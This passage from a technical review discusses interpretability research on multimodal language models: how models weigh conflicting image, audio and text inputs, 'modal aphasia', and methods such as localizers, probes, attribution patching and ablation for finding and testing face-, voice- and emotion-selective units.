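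They also blocked attention from the words of the answer to the picture's vectors, in nine neighbouring layers at a time. When they did this in the late layers and asked about the sound of mismatched clips, the descriptions improved by roughly half, to nearly the level of the matched clips. Blocking attention to the sound instead lowered the score by up to half. In matched clips, blocking either one lowered the score for sound by only about 10 percent, because the model could use the other.

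It is less clear where in the model the picture comes to dominate. Selvakumar and colleagues place this in the deep layers, partly because the model pays much more attention to the picture there. *From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 3B model with multiple-choice questions about people talking in videos. It found that most of the attention to the picture in the late layers went to a few vectors with unusually large values, which attract attention whatever they contain. Cutting the text off from both picture and sound in layer 31 and later barely changed accuracy, which was 42.52 percent, compared with 42.24 percent normally. By then, the information had already passed into the question's vectors, mostly in the middle layers.

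This is a good reason to distrust attention as a measure of what a model uses. But it doesn't explain the blocking experiment, in which the late layers made a real difference to the descriptions. The two tasks may work differently, since a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, whereas a model writing a description can attend to the picture again before each new word. Suharitdamrong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They did not test mismatched clips.

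### Speech against text

Written text can also override what a model hears. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) gave two audio models a spoken sentence and a written one that differed in one fact. The recording might say that closed stations appear in normal font on a map, while the text said that open stations do. The models then had to choose between "open" and "closed".

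A model with no preference would follow the text half the time. Qwen2-Audio followed it about 70 percent of the time when the text came after the speech, but only 47 to 50 percent when the speech came last. Some of its apparent bias towards text was therefore a bias towards the most recent input. The other model, Ultravox, followed the text 56 to 66 percent of the time, whichever came first.

Cho and colleagues next identified the components that mattered most for answering from text alone and from speech alone. The components that processed the written and spoken sentences hardly overlapped in Qwen2-Audio (a Jaccard overlap of about 0.01) but overlapped more in Ultravox (above 0.40). In both models, the overlap was much larger where the model processed the question and produced the answer. They then disabled the text components at the positions of the written sentence by setting them to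 their average activity. The share of answers that followed the speech rose from 33 to 82 percent for Qwen2-Audio on the questions about adjectives, and from 18 to 95 percent for Ultravox on the questions about numbers.

They conclude that the text components actively suppress the speech, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Once the text is unreadable, speech is the only evidence left, so the answers should move towards it even if the model had merely been weighing speech against text. The experiment does show that the models had kept the spoken fact in a usable form. A gentler intervention supports this. Cho and colleagues copied the speech vectors from a late layer into an earlier one and ran the model again, leaving the text unchanged. Averaged over eight languages and four kinds of question, the share of answers that followed the speech rose by 16 percentage points to 46 percent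 in Qwen2-Audio, and by 7 points to 48 percent in Ultravox.

### Tone of voice against words

Those experiments concerned only the literal words. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, tested whether mismatches between words and voice, such as cheerful words in an angry voice, mislead models that have to name the speaker's emotion. They looked for mismatches in existing recordings of scripted sentences, scenes from the television series *Friends* and people giving their opinions online. They rated the words and the voice separately for how pleasant, excited and dominant they were, and used the distance between the two ratings to estimate the size of the mismatch. The estimates agreed moderately well with human judgements (a correlation of 0.65).

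When OpenAI's GPT-audio received both the recording and the transcript, each standard deviation of extra mismatch multiplied its odds of error by 1.15 to 1.25, depending on the collection. This effect is modest, since multiplying the odds by 1.25 would raise a 20 percent error rate to about 24 percent. For two other models, the results on *Friends* and the online opinions were too uncertain to show any effect.

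Simple classifiers trained on the ratings of the scripted sentences did better when words and voice clashed, apparently because the clash helped to identify the emotion. Jing and Laban therefore suggest that GPT-audio's difficulty lies in how it combines the two sources. But in the online opinions, GPT-audio's errors rose just as much with mismatch when it had only the transcript, so at least some of those clips must have been difficult for a reason other than combining words and voice.

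An error count also doesn't show which source the model followed. Jing and Laban cite other experiments that used deliberately conflicting inputs, and in those, audio models mostly followed the words.

### Clinical tests

Clinicians use standard tests to work out which parts of a patient's vision are impaired. In late 2024, vision researchers used 29 tasks from such tests and 22 from experimental psychology to test GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. The models had to name objects, choose the best match for an image, judge whether two images were the same in some respect, or answer yes-or-no questions. The researchers compared the models' scores with those of healthy adults.

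Clinicians would usually consider a score more than two standard deviations below the healthy average a significant impairment. By this standard, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were each impaired on 18 of 50 tests, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 16. (One test lacked the necessary data on healthy people.) All three had similar strengths and weaknesses. They named ordinary objects slightly better than people did, even from outlines or silhouettes, but had trouble comparing the lengths of lines or the sizes of circles. They could name letters and simple shapes, but did considerably worse when these overlapped.

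This combination would be puzzling in a patient, because people find the failed tasks trivial. The models may never have learned to make such comparisons, since internet captions rarely mention which of two lines is longer. Or they may represent the lines well enough but fail to use the information in their answers. There is some evidence for this second explanation in open models, whose vision encoders seem to capture spatial relations that the decoder makes little use of.

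The tests cannot distinguish between these explanations, and their design allows another. Most of the naming tasks also tested object recognition, so the models may have been good at naming rather than at recognition. Some tests had only five questions. The comparison with healthy adults is also less informative for a model than for a patient. A clinician can assume that a patient's brain was once organised like other people's, and uses the scores to infer what has changed. A model has no such earlier state, so a low score isn't evidence of a damaged part. Only one of the six sets of tests used faces, and none used voices, so the results provide little evidence about whether models process faces and voices separately.

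### Modal aphasia

Aphasia is the loss of the ability to produce or understand language. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, borrowed the word for models that can draw something from memory but cannot describe it. They asked ChatGPT-5 to draw the posters of nine famous films, including *The Matrix* and *Back to the Future*, and in separate conversations to describe the same posters. Another model compared the drawings and descriptions with the originals, using a checklist for each poster, and the researchers corrected its work by hand.

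The drawings failed about 6 percent of the checklist items, and the descriptions failed about 45 percent. ChatGPT-5 drew the poster for the second *Harry Potter* film almost perfectly, with Harry holding a sword. In its description, Harry held a wand, and Dumbledore, Snape and Draco Malfoy stood behind him, although none of those three is on the poster.

Some of this difference comes from the way Aerni and colleagues built the checklists. They added an item for each invented character or object they found in either kind of output. The drawings contained none, so the descriptions were bound to fail nearly all of these items. They failed 20 of 21 in the round of grading for which the paper gives full counts. Without those items, the gap is smaller but still large. The descriptions failed 43 of 122 items (35 percent) and the drawings failed 6 (5 percent).

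Aerni and colleagues also chose posters that the model had memorised well, and when it produced several drawings they kept the most accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Grok could not reproduce the posters, so they could not be included. OpenAI has not disclosed how ChatGPT-5 produces images. If it passes the request to a separate image generator, it would be unsurprising if the part that writes text could not describe the result.

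To rule this out, the researchers used two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, each of which uses one language model for both images and text. They invented 600 people, each with a name and a portrait, and trained the models to draw the right portrait when given the name. They changed only the language model, not the parts that encode and decode images. Both models learned to draw the faces accurately. The models then answered multiple-choice questions about each person's eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessories. Their accuracy was only about a third as high as in the drawings, and barely above the roughly 20 percent expected from guessing.

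In a second experiment, Aerni and colleagues made up words for colours, patterns, shapes and positions and trained the models to draw combinations of them. The models could also draw combinations they had not seen in training, so they must have learned what each word contributed to the picture rather than only a fixed picture for each name. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place about 97 percent of the time, but when asked which position a made-up word stood for, it did worse than the 25 percent expected from guessing.

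The difficulty of the questions is unlikely to explain these results, since choosing one hairstyle from five ought to be easier than drawing it. Harmon is poor at answering questions in general, but it did clearly better than chance when the researchers put a description of the person in the question, with the key details in German. Even so, this is a single dissociation. The opposite case would be a model that describes the faces correctly but cannot draw them.

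### Separate stores or a failure of access

Aerni and colleagues compare modal aphasia with optic aphasia, in which patients recognise an object by sight but cannot name it. These patients still know what the object is but cannot get from seeing it to its name. The models might likewise have one memory of each face that they can use when drawing but not when writing, or they might have a memory for drawing and none for writing.

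In the experiment with invented people, only the language model changed, so it must contain whatever the models learned about the faces. But one network can hold several separate memories, and the training went only from names to pictures, so the models never had to describe a face in words. Language models have a similar problem within text alone. After learning that A is B, they often cannot answer when asked what B is, and this can be explained without separate stores for two kinds of input. Aerni and colleagues suspect that modal aphasia has a similar cause, because websites show the title of a film with its poster far more often than with a description of the poster.

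The experiments with conflicting inputs give better evidence for a failure of access than those on modal aphasia. Selvakumar and colleagues could read the missing sound from the model's activity while it was giving the wrong description, and could restore much of it by blocking the picture. The modal aphasia experiments show only that the weights contain enough information to produce the face when the model draws. That information may never become active when the model answers a question in words.

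A probe could help to settle this. Suppose a trained model draws an invented woman with green eyes but cannot name their colour. A researcher could ask the model in words what colour her eyes are, and test whether a probe can read "green" from the model's activity at her name. If the probe succeeds, the model has retrieved the colour but failed to report it. Otherwise, the model may not have retrieved the colour, or the colour may have a form that the probe misses.

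Another test would be to train the model to describe 100 of the invented people in words and then ask it about the other 500. If it could describe them too, its writing would have gained access to a memory that it already had for drawing. If it still guessed, the memories used for writing and drawing would more likely be separate.

Aerni and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to visualise each poster before describing it, and the descriptions still contained far more errors than the drawings. But ChatGPT-5 could not produce an image while it was reasoning. A model that first drew the poster and looked at its drawing might well describe the poster accurately. That would be a practical remedy, but the model would be reading the details off a picture and might still have no direct access to the memory when writing.

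## Finding the units that respond to a face, a voice or a word

Researchers have to choose which part of a model to damage before they can damage it. A large decoder has over a million neurons, and its design doesn't assign any of them to faces or voices. Researchers can compare a unit's responses to two sets of stimuli, count how often it fires for each of several categories, estimate its effect on the model's answer, or train a classifier to find informative directions. These methods measure different things, so they can select different units in the same model.

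### Localizer contrasts

To find the face area in a volunteer's brain, neuroscientists scan the brain while the person looks at faces and objects, and look for the places that respond more to faces. They call this comparison a localizer. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) adapted the localizer to language models. They compared each unit's responses to sentences and to lists of non-words, and selected the units that best distinguished between them. Disabling these units impaired the models' language more than disabling the same number of other units.

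A localizer takes two sets of stimuli and gives each unit a score. Suppose a unit's responses average *m*₁ for *n* faces and *m*₂ for *n* objects, with standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂. Two common scores are

*d′* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) ÷ √((*s*₁² + *s*₂²) ÷ 2)

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) ÷ √((*s*₁² + *s*₂²) ÷ *n*)

A unit's *d′* measures the difference between its average responses to two kinds of stimuli, such as faces and objects, relative to how much those responses vary. The *t* statistic also grows with the number of stimuli, since *t* equals *d′* × √(*n* ÷ 2), where *n* is the number of stimuli of each kind. A unit with a *d′* of 0.2 has a *t* of 1.4 with 100 faces and 100 objects, but 14 with 10,000 of each, so a very large *t* can come from a weak preference.

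For Topo-Omni, AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted faces with objects, printed words with objects, human voices with other sounds, and spoken non-words with recordings scrambled to remove the speech but keep its basic acoustic features. "Face-selective" can mean a slight preference that many units share. The 339 units they selected for faces had a *d′* of 0.36. If the responses follow bell curves, a face would excite such a unit more than another stimulus would about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a unit with no preference. For the 261 units selected for printed words, with a *d′* of 0.19, the figure is about 55 percent. The 622 units that preferred typed sentences to non-words were much more selective, with a *d′* of 1.39, or about 84 percent.

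A unit that responds more to faces than to objects might be responding to skin colour or round shapes, so identifying what it prefers depends on the control stimuli. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) describes a stricter control from neuroscience, scrambled faces, which keep the low-level content of a face but lose its arrangement. It also notes that researchers have found face-selective units in untrained networks. These networks can't recognise anyone, so their units' preference for faces must be an accident of how their random connections process different pictures.

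### Firing rates and the margin score

A localizer compares two conditions, but an emotion test may have five. In their study of speech and faces, Zhao and colleagues used a score designed for several categories, the contrastive activation margin. They showed the model labelled examples of each emotion and calculated every neuron's firing rate, which is the share of positions in the input at which its activity is above zero. The score is

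margin = highest firing rate − second-highest firing rate.

The neuron gets this score for the emotion with the highest rate and zero for all the others. The "anger neurons" are the 0.5 percent of neurons with the highest scores for anger. Here are invented firing rates for three neurons.

| Neuron | Anger | Fear | Happiness | Neutral | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
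| B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron A fires most for anger and next most for fear, so its score for anger is the margin between the two rates, 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12. Neuron B scores 0.01 and neuron C 0.003. Ranking by raw firing rate for anger would put B first, because it fires almost everywhere. Ranking by entropy, a measure of how evenly a neuron's firing is spread over the emotions, would put C first, because it fires rarely and mostly for anger. A fourth rule uses the distance between a neuron's rate for anger and its average rate for all five emotions. This distance is 0.18 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.003 for C, which gives the same order as the margin.

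In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) compared all four rules on recordings of emotional speech. For each emotion they disabled the top 0.5 percent of neurons and measured the change in accuracy on that emotion and on the others. The table gives the average results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, in percentage points.

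| Rule | Neuron it favours above | Change on the chosen emotion | Change on other emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | B | −7.62 | −7.33 |
| Entropy | C | +1.04 | +0.04 |
| Distance from average | A | −13.09 | +0.19 |
| Margin | A | −13.50 | +1.75 |

Neurons chosen by raw firing rate were important to the model's performance but were not specific to the chosen emotion. In another model, Audio Flamingo 3, disabling them lowered accuracy by about 35 points on every emotion. Disabling the neurons chosen by entropy had little effect on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, perhaps because many of them, like C, rarely fire. If Zhao, Schuller and Sisman had tried only these two rules, they might have concluded that the model had no specialised emotion neurons.

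The margin also misses some informative neurons. A neuron that is inactive only for anger gets a score of zero for anger, although the distance rule would detect it. Both rules ignore how strongly a neuron fires, because they treat any activity above zero the same.

### Attribution patching

None of these scores takes account of what the rest of the model does with a neuron's activity. Attribution patching does, but it needs pairs of inputs that differ in one respect and have different right answers. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used it to study 46 text tasks. In one of their examples, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". A neuron's score for this pair is

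attribution = (activity for "keys" − activity for "key") × gradient.

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for "are" over "is" changes with the neuron's activity. Suppose a neuron's activity is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and its gradient is 0.2. Its attribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.3, so setting its activity to 0.5 while the model processes "keys" should weaken the preference for "are" by about 0.3. A second neuron with the same two activities but a gradient of zero would have an attribution of zero, although a localizer that compared activity for plural and singular nouns would give both neurons the same score.

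Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and selected the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest totals. The method is fast because a single backward pass gives the gradients of all the neurons, whereas swapping the activity of each neuron in turn would take over a million runs. However, the method assumes that each neuron's effect changes linearly with its activity. If the effect has levelled off, the gradient can be close to zero even though swapping the neuron's activity would change the answer.

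Good pairs are also harder to find for faces and voices than for sentences. Two photographs of the same woman, one smiling and one frowning, would make a reasonable pair for emotion. But photographs of two different people differ in hair, lighting and much else, and a neuron that affects the answer through any of these differences would get a high score. The two recordings in a pair must also be the same length for their positions to correspond.

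### Probes and subspaces

Researchers use probes to find directions instead of neurons. A probe learns a list of weights **w** and a constant *b* for each label, such as a speaker's name, from the labelled vectors of one layer. It then assigns a new vector **x** the label with the highest value of **w** · **x** + *b*, where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. This gives the researcher the probe's accuracy on new examples and the weights, which define a subspace that the researcher can remove.

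A classifier's accuracy depends on how the researcher prepares the vectors. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, a simple classifier that assigned each vector to the emotion with the nearest average was right only 24 to 40 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. One or two directions with large variation dominated all the averages. After whitening, which rescales the vectors so that no direction dominates, the same classifier was right more than 90 percent of the time, so the original vectors already contained the information it had mostly missed.

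Even when a subspace contains information about speakers, the rest of the layer may contain the same information. Suppose two neurons both carry a perfect copy of the speaker's identity. A probe could identify every speaker using only the first. If the researcher then removed the direction that the probe had found, a new probe could still identify every speaker from the second neuron.

*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) measures a subspace's retention, which is how accurately a new probe can read a concept from inside it, and its leakage, which is how accurately a new probe can read the concept from outside it. The paper tests subspaces for gender and profession in the text model BERT, using short biographies. An ordinary probe and LEACE, a method that tries to erase every trace a linear probe could find, both produced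 subspaces that retained as much information as the whole layer. But the ordinary probe's subspaces left substantial information outside, while LEACE's left almost none. If a model still recognises voices after a researcher removes the directions a probe found, it may be using copies of the voice information that the probe missed.

Naowarat and colleagues also measure how well a probe can read a second kind of information from the subspace, and how much worse a probe reads it from what remains after the subspace is removed. These measurements test separability more directly. The two kinds of information are well separated if a probe reads the second poorly from the subspace, but reads it almost as well as before once the subspace is removed.

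### How much overlap chance would produce

Once researchers have found one set of neurons that respond to faces and another that respond to voices, they can count how many neurons the sets share. The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. A small overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how much to expect by chance.

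Suppose a model has *N* neurons and each set is a random selection of a fraction *r* of them. Each set then contains *rN* neurons. A neuron has a chance of *r* × *r* of being in both, so the sets should share about *r*²*N* neurons. The number in either set is *rN* + *rN* − *r*²*N*, because adding the two sets counts the shared neurons twice. The expected overlap is therefore approximately

*r*²*N* ÷ (2*rN* − *r*²*N*) = *r* ÷ (2 − *r*).

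When *r* is 0.5 percent, the overlap expected by chance is 0.005 ÷ 1.995, or about 0.25 percent. In a model with 500,000 neurons, each set would have 2,500 neurons, and the two sets would share about 12 or 13 by chance. Even an overlap of 3 percent is about 12 times the level expected by chance.

In Han and colleagues' comparison, for example, tasks from different domains, such as grammar and arithmetic, shared 3.0 percent of their top neurons on average. The paper rightly describes these sets as largely distinct, but they shared about 60 times as many neurons as random sets would. Each set held 0.1 percent of the model's neurons, so two random sets would overlap by only about 0.05 percent.

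However, comparison with random sets can exaggerate how much two abilities have in common. If all the face neurons and all the voice neurons lie in the same tenth of the network, each set takes up 5 percent of that tenth, and the overlap expected by chance rises from 0.25 to about 2.6 percent. Such clustering matters for emotion neurons, which Zhao and colleagues found mostly in the middle and late layers. A fairer comparison would use random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer as the real sets. Researchers could also check whether the neurons for angry faces overlap more with those for angry voices than with those for sad voices, since neurons that help with any emotion question should appear in both overlaps.

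### Choices that change the result

All the scoring methods rank the units, and the researcher decides how many of the top units to count. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), for example, disabling the top 0.5 percent of units for grammar lowered performance on a grammar test by an average of 5.34 percent, compared with 0.97 percent for the same number of random units. With the top 5 percent, the figures were 15.17 and 12.72 percent, so disabling random units did most of the same damage. The cutoff also affects how much the units found for different tasks overlap. When Han and colleagues widened their cutoff from 0.05 to 5 percent, the average overlap between tasks from the same domain fell from 5.4 times the overlap between tasks from different domains to 1.4 times.

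The choice of positions also matters. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last position before the answer, while Zhao and colleagues counted all positions except padding and instructions. Counting so many positions can hide a neuron that detects faces. If a face covers 16 of a picture's 256 vectors, a neuron that fires at all 16 and nowhere else has a firing rate of only about 6 percent. Scoring only the last position is more likely to find neurons that help to choose the answer, and a model could well use the same ones for faces and voices. Cho and colleagues' speech and text components likewise overlapped most at the question and answer.

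Many researchers select units using only examples that the model answers correctly, because mistakes would add noise to the averages. But then every angry face comes with the answer "angry", so a neuron that responds to angry faces can't be distinguished from one that helps produce that answer. Zhao and colleagues shuffled the letters of the answer options, which rules out neurons tied to a particular letter but not neurons that represent the chosen emotion in general. Including mistakes could help separate the two. When the model calls an angry face sad, a neuron that responds to the face should still fire as it does for other angry faces, while one that helps produce the answer should fire as it does when the answer is "sad".

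The examples used to select units should also be different from those used to test them. A method that always takes the top 0.5 percent will return a set of units even if no unit has a real preference. Among a million units that respond at random, 5,000 would still have a *t* above about 2.6, which would look like strong evidence for each one. Their apparent preference would vanish on new stimuli. AlKhamissi and colleagues guarded against this by selecting units on odd-numbered runs of the localizer and measuring them on even-numbered ones, or the reverse. Subspaces also need to be tested on separate data. LEACE guarantees that a linear probe will find nothing outside its subspace, but only in the data used to estimate it. Naowarat and colleagues used separate data to find the subspace, train the probe and test it, and the probe still found some information outside the subspace.

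### Responding, encoding and being used

Researchers can easily confuse units that respond to faces, units that encode faces and units that the model uses to recognise faces. Localizers and margins measure whether a unit responds to faces, meaning that its activity tends to differ when a face is present. Probes measure whether a group of units encodes faces, meaning that someone could tell from their activity alone whether a face was present. The model uses those units to recognise faces if changing their activity changes its answers about faces. Attribution patching estimates this effect, but only an intervention can test it directly.

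Units that each respond weakly can together encode something well. If the 339 face units in Topo-Omni varied independently, adding up their activity would raise the *d′* from 0.36 to about 6.6, enough to detect a face almost without error. The real figure must be lower because the model's training encourages neighbouring units to respond alike. Even a high combined *d′* would not show that the decoder uses these units.

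*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) found that the units that respond most strongly to a task are often not the ones the model uses to perform it. The researchers tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with two localizers from neuroscience. The first looked for units involved in reasoning about other minds by comparing responses to ten stories about someone's false belief with responses to ten about an outdated photograph. The second compared responses to hard and easy arithmetic. In each model, the researchers set the 1 percent of units with the strongest responses to zero, then compared the damage with the effect of zeroing the 1 percent with the weakest responses and of zeroing random units.

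Disabling the strongest responders did not lower the scores significantly more than the controls did on any of the six tests. On one mathematics test, disabling the weakest responders did significantly more harm than either alternative. The arithmetic units also mattered more than the units found with social stories on all three tests of social reasoning.

Jamaa and colleagues suspect that their stimuli were too few and too narrow, and that looking only at the output of each block of the network was too coarse. Another possible explanation for the arithmetic result is that the localizer compared hard sums with easy ones, so it may have picked units that help with any demanding task, including a complicated story. The weakest-responding units can still matter even if their activity hardly changes. If later layers rely on a unit's usual value, setting it to zero would disturb those layers.

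Localizers have worked in other cases, finding units that mattered for language and, in Topo-Omni, for recognising faces. Those cases compared sentences with non-words, or faces with objects, which differ far more obviously than two kinds of story. Because localizers can fail, a researcher who finds voice units with one still has to show that the model uses them.

Encoding and use can also come apart, as *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* reports for emotion in three omni-modal models. For each layer, its authors measured how accurately a probe trained on sounds or pictures could read the emotion of a text. They then pushed the layer's activity along the direction for an emotion and measured how strongly an outside classifier detected that emotion in what the model wrote. The best layers for the two were far apart. (The numbering starts at zero.)

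| Model | Number of layers | Best layer to read | Best layer to steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, pushing layer 27 towards joy raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, no more than pushing it in a random direction. Pushing layer 18 raised it by 0.15, and pushing four layers at once raised it by 0.55. The paper's headline 26-fold difference compares those four layers with layer 27 alone. Layer 18 alone had about seven times the effect of layer 27, but with only 30 prompts its result was just compatible with no effect. A larger run with 20 prompts and five random seeds found an increase of 0.19 for layer 18.

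Layer 27 is the model's last, so no later layer can process the change. Words for the target emotion were typically among the model's top candidates by layer 23, which suggests that its output was already largely determined. Cho and Park's early layer failed because the model had not yet formed its answer at that point.

The gap may also be partly due to a difference in tasks, since the probe detected the emotion in text the model received, while steering changed the mood of text the model wrote. Still, layers where the probe worked better tended to be somewhat better for steering too (correlations of 0.36 to 0.55). In MiniCPM-o-4.5, pushing four layers towards joy had almost no effect, so the position of its best steering layer is weak evidence for the paper's claim that steering works in the same zone of all three models.

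## Disabling units and measuring the damage

A localizer or a probe can suggest that a model uses certain units to recognise faces. To test this directly, a researcher changes the units' activity and records which answers change. Ablation disables the units, while steering strengthens their activity or shifts it in a chosen direction. The result depends partly on the values the researcher gives the units and partly on how the rest of the model responds.

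### What to write in place of a unit's activity

Later layers still take input from a disabled unit, so the researcher has to choose what value it outputs. Zero ablation sets the value to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average activity over many inputs. Replacement ablation sets it to the unit's activity for a different input, such as a picture of someone else.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these choices on a single scale. Suppose that a unit's activity is 6 for a picture of Anna and 4 for a similar picture of Beth. At the midpoint, 5, it favours neither. When the picture shows Anna, the "dose" of a value *v* is

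dose = (*v* − 5) ÷ (6 − 5).

| Intervention | Value written | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +1 |
| Mean ablation (if the average over all inputs is 5.2) | 5.2 | +0.2 |
| Replacement with the value for Beth | 4 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −5 |
| Steering (multiplying by 1.5) | 9 | +4 |

Zero ablation here removes the evidence for Anna, but it also moves the unit's value five times as far to Beth's side of the midpoint as a real picture of Beth would. If the unit never falls below 3 in normal use, the later layers have not been trained on a value of zero, and the resulting errors may have little to do with faces.

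Ahmad and colleagues tested different doses on four text models that judged whether statements were true. They changed one or two neurons that strongly influenced the judgment, then measured how much components in later layers contributed to it. At doses between −1 and +1, most of these contributions changed roughly linearly with the dose. They levelled off below −1, so the effect of an extreme dose doesn't reliably predict the effect of a normal one.

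Replacement ablation keeps every unit within its normal range, but the combination may still be unusual because some units now respond to Beth and the rest to Anna. It also gives the model false information instead of none. Han and colleagues compared the three methods on the text model Qwen2.5-32B by disabling the neurons that mattered most for one language task. Accuracy on other language tasks fell by 19.6 percentage points with replacement, 8.5 with zeros and 6.2 with averages. A large loss under replacement therefore shows that false information in these neurons can cause errors, but the model may still perform well without them.

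### Steering

Steering tests the opposite prediction. If a group of units represents anger, strengthening it should make the model answer "angry" more often. Zhao and colleagues multiply the chosen neurons' activity by 1.5, while other researchers add a fixed vector to a layer's output. Unlike multiplication, an added vector can activate a neuron whose activity is zero.

Ablation can lower a score simply by breaking something the task needs. Such damage is a harder explanation to defend when strengthening some units moves the answers towards one particular emotion, so successful steering is better evidence of what the units represent. But a steered model that calls every face angry will score perfectly on angry faces, so researchers also need to count how often it calls other faces angry. Even with this check, the units may help to produce the answer rather than to read the face.

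### Baselines, controls and sizes

A full test starts with the undamaged model's score on every task. The researcher then disables the face units and repeats all the tasks, including those unrelated to faces, using examples that were not used to select the units.

Disabling the same number of randomly chosen units shows how much of the loss would occur whichever units were disabled. One random set could be unusually harmless or harmful, so Zhao and colleagues averaged the results of five. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) used a stricter control for image classifiers, comparing each group of neurons with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. If a group were no different from the random ones, disabling it would have a 1 in 20 chance of doing the most damage. Units chosen for another category, such as buildings, would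 be an even stricter control, because they would probably be about as active as the face units.

Researchers also need to vary how many neurons they disable, because a wider cutoff includes neurons that are less specialised. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues disabled the top 0.05 percent of neurons for one task, and accuracy fell by 15.0 points on tasks of the same kind and by 1.2 points on tasks of other kinds. When they disabled the top 5 percent, the losses were 43.0 and 16.6 points.

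### A matrix of damage

The results fit into a matrix with a row for each set of disabled units and a column for each task. In this invented example, a model identifies people from a face, a voice or a written description. Every question has four options, so guessing gives 25 percent accuracy.

| Units disabled | Face task (% correct) | Voice task (% correct) | Text task (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
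| None | 85 | 35 | 85 |
| Random units | 84 | 35 | 84 |
| Face units | 40 | 31 | 82 |
| Voice units | 79 | 27 | 82 |
| Text units | 82 | 33 | 43 |

One simple measure of how specialised a set of units is compares the losses within its row:

selectivity = loss on the units' own task − average loss on the other tasks.

Disabling the face units lowers performance by 45 points on faces, 4 on voices and 3 on text. Their selectivity is the drop on faces minus the average drop on the other two, or 45 − 3.5 = 41.5 points. The text units have a selectivity of 39.5 points, but the voice units have only 3.5 and look hardly specialised.

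But the model was poor at recognising voices to begin with. Its score of 35 percent was only 10 points above guessing, so it could not lose much. Psychologists call this a floor effect. To allow for it, the researcher can divide each loss by the most the model could lose before it was merely guessing:

share lost = (baseline − score after damage) ÷ (baseline − chance).

| Units disabled | Share lost on faces | Share lost on voices | Share lost on text | Selectivity |
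|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face units | 75% | 40% | 5% | 52.5 |
| Voice units | 10% | 80% | 5% | 72.5 |
| Text units | 5% | 20% | 70% | 57.5 |

After this correction, the voice units are the most selective of the three. Disabling the face units, which had seemed to leave voice recognition intact, removed 40 percent of the model's small ability to recognise voices. However, the correction does not make the voice test more precise. With 200 questions, a score of 35 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, so a loss of 4 points could be due to chance. An easier voice task would be better than any correction.

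Some real models score this close to chance. In Zhao and colleagues' test, MiniCPM-o-4.5 recognised the emotion in speech only 27.47 percent of the time, where guessing would give 20 percent. Its average score could fall by only about 7 points before reaching that level.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues at MIT have produced the most complete matrix of this kind, although it covers only text. They used 46 tasks from four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. In a physical task, a model might have to judge whether a rubber duck floats or sinks, and in a social one, whether someone who gives orders is a boss or a subordinate. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

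Each question came in two versions with different right answers. The researchers included a task only if a model answered both versions correctly at least 60 percent of the time. Guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time, so this threshold largely avoids floor effects. They used attribution patching to select the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task. They then gave the model each of the other tasks and replaced those neurons' activity with its value for the other version of the question.

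Tasks from the same domain shared an average of 12.9 percent of their top neurons, compared with 3.0 percent for tasks from different domains. Disabling one task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5 points on tasks outside it. The table gives the average losses in percentage points.

| Domain of the disabled neurons | Number of tasks | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
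|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning has so many tasks that it supplies about two-thirds of the within-domain comparisons. If each domain counted equally, the average within-domain loss would be about 19 points instead of 25.9. The evidence for separate neurons is strongest for language and formal reasoning and weakest for social reasoning, where the result was not statistically significant.

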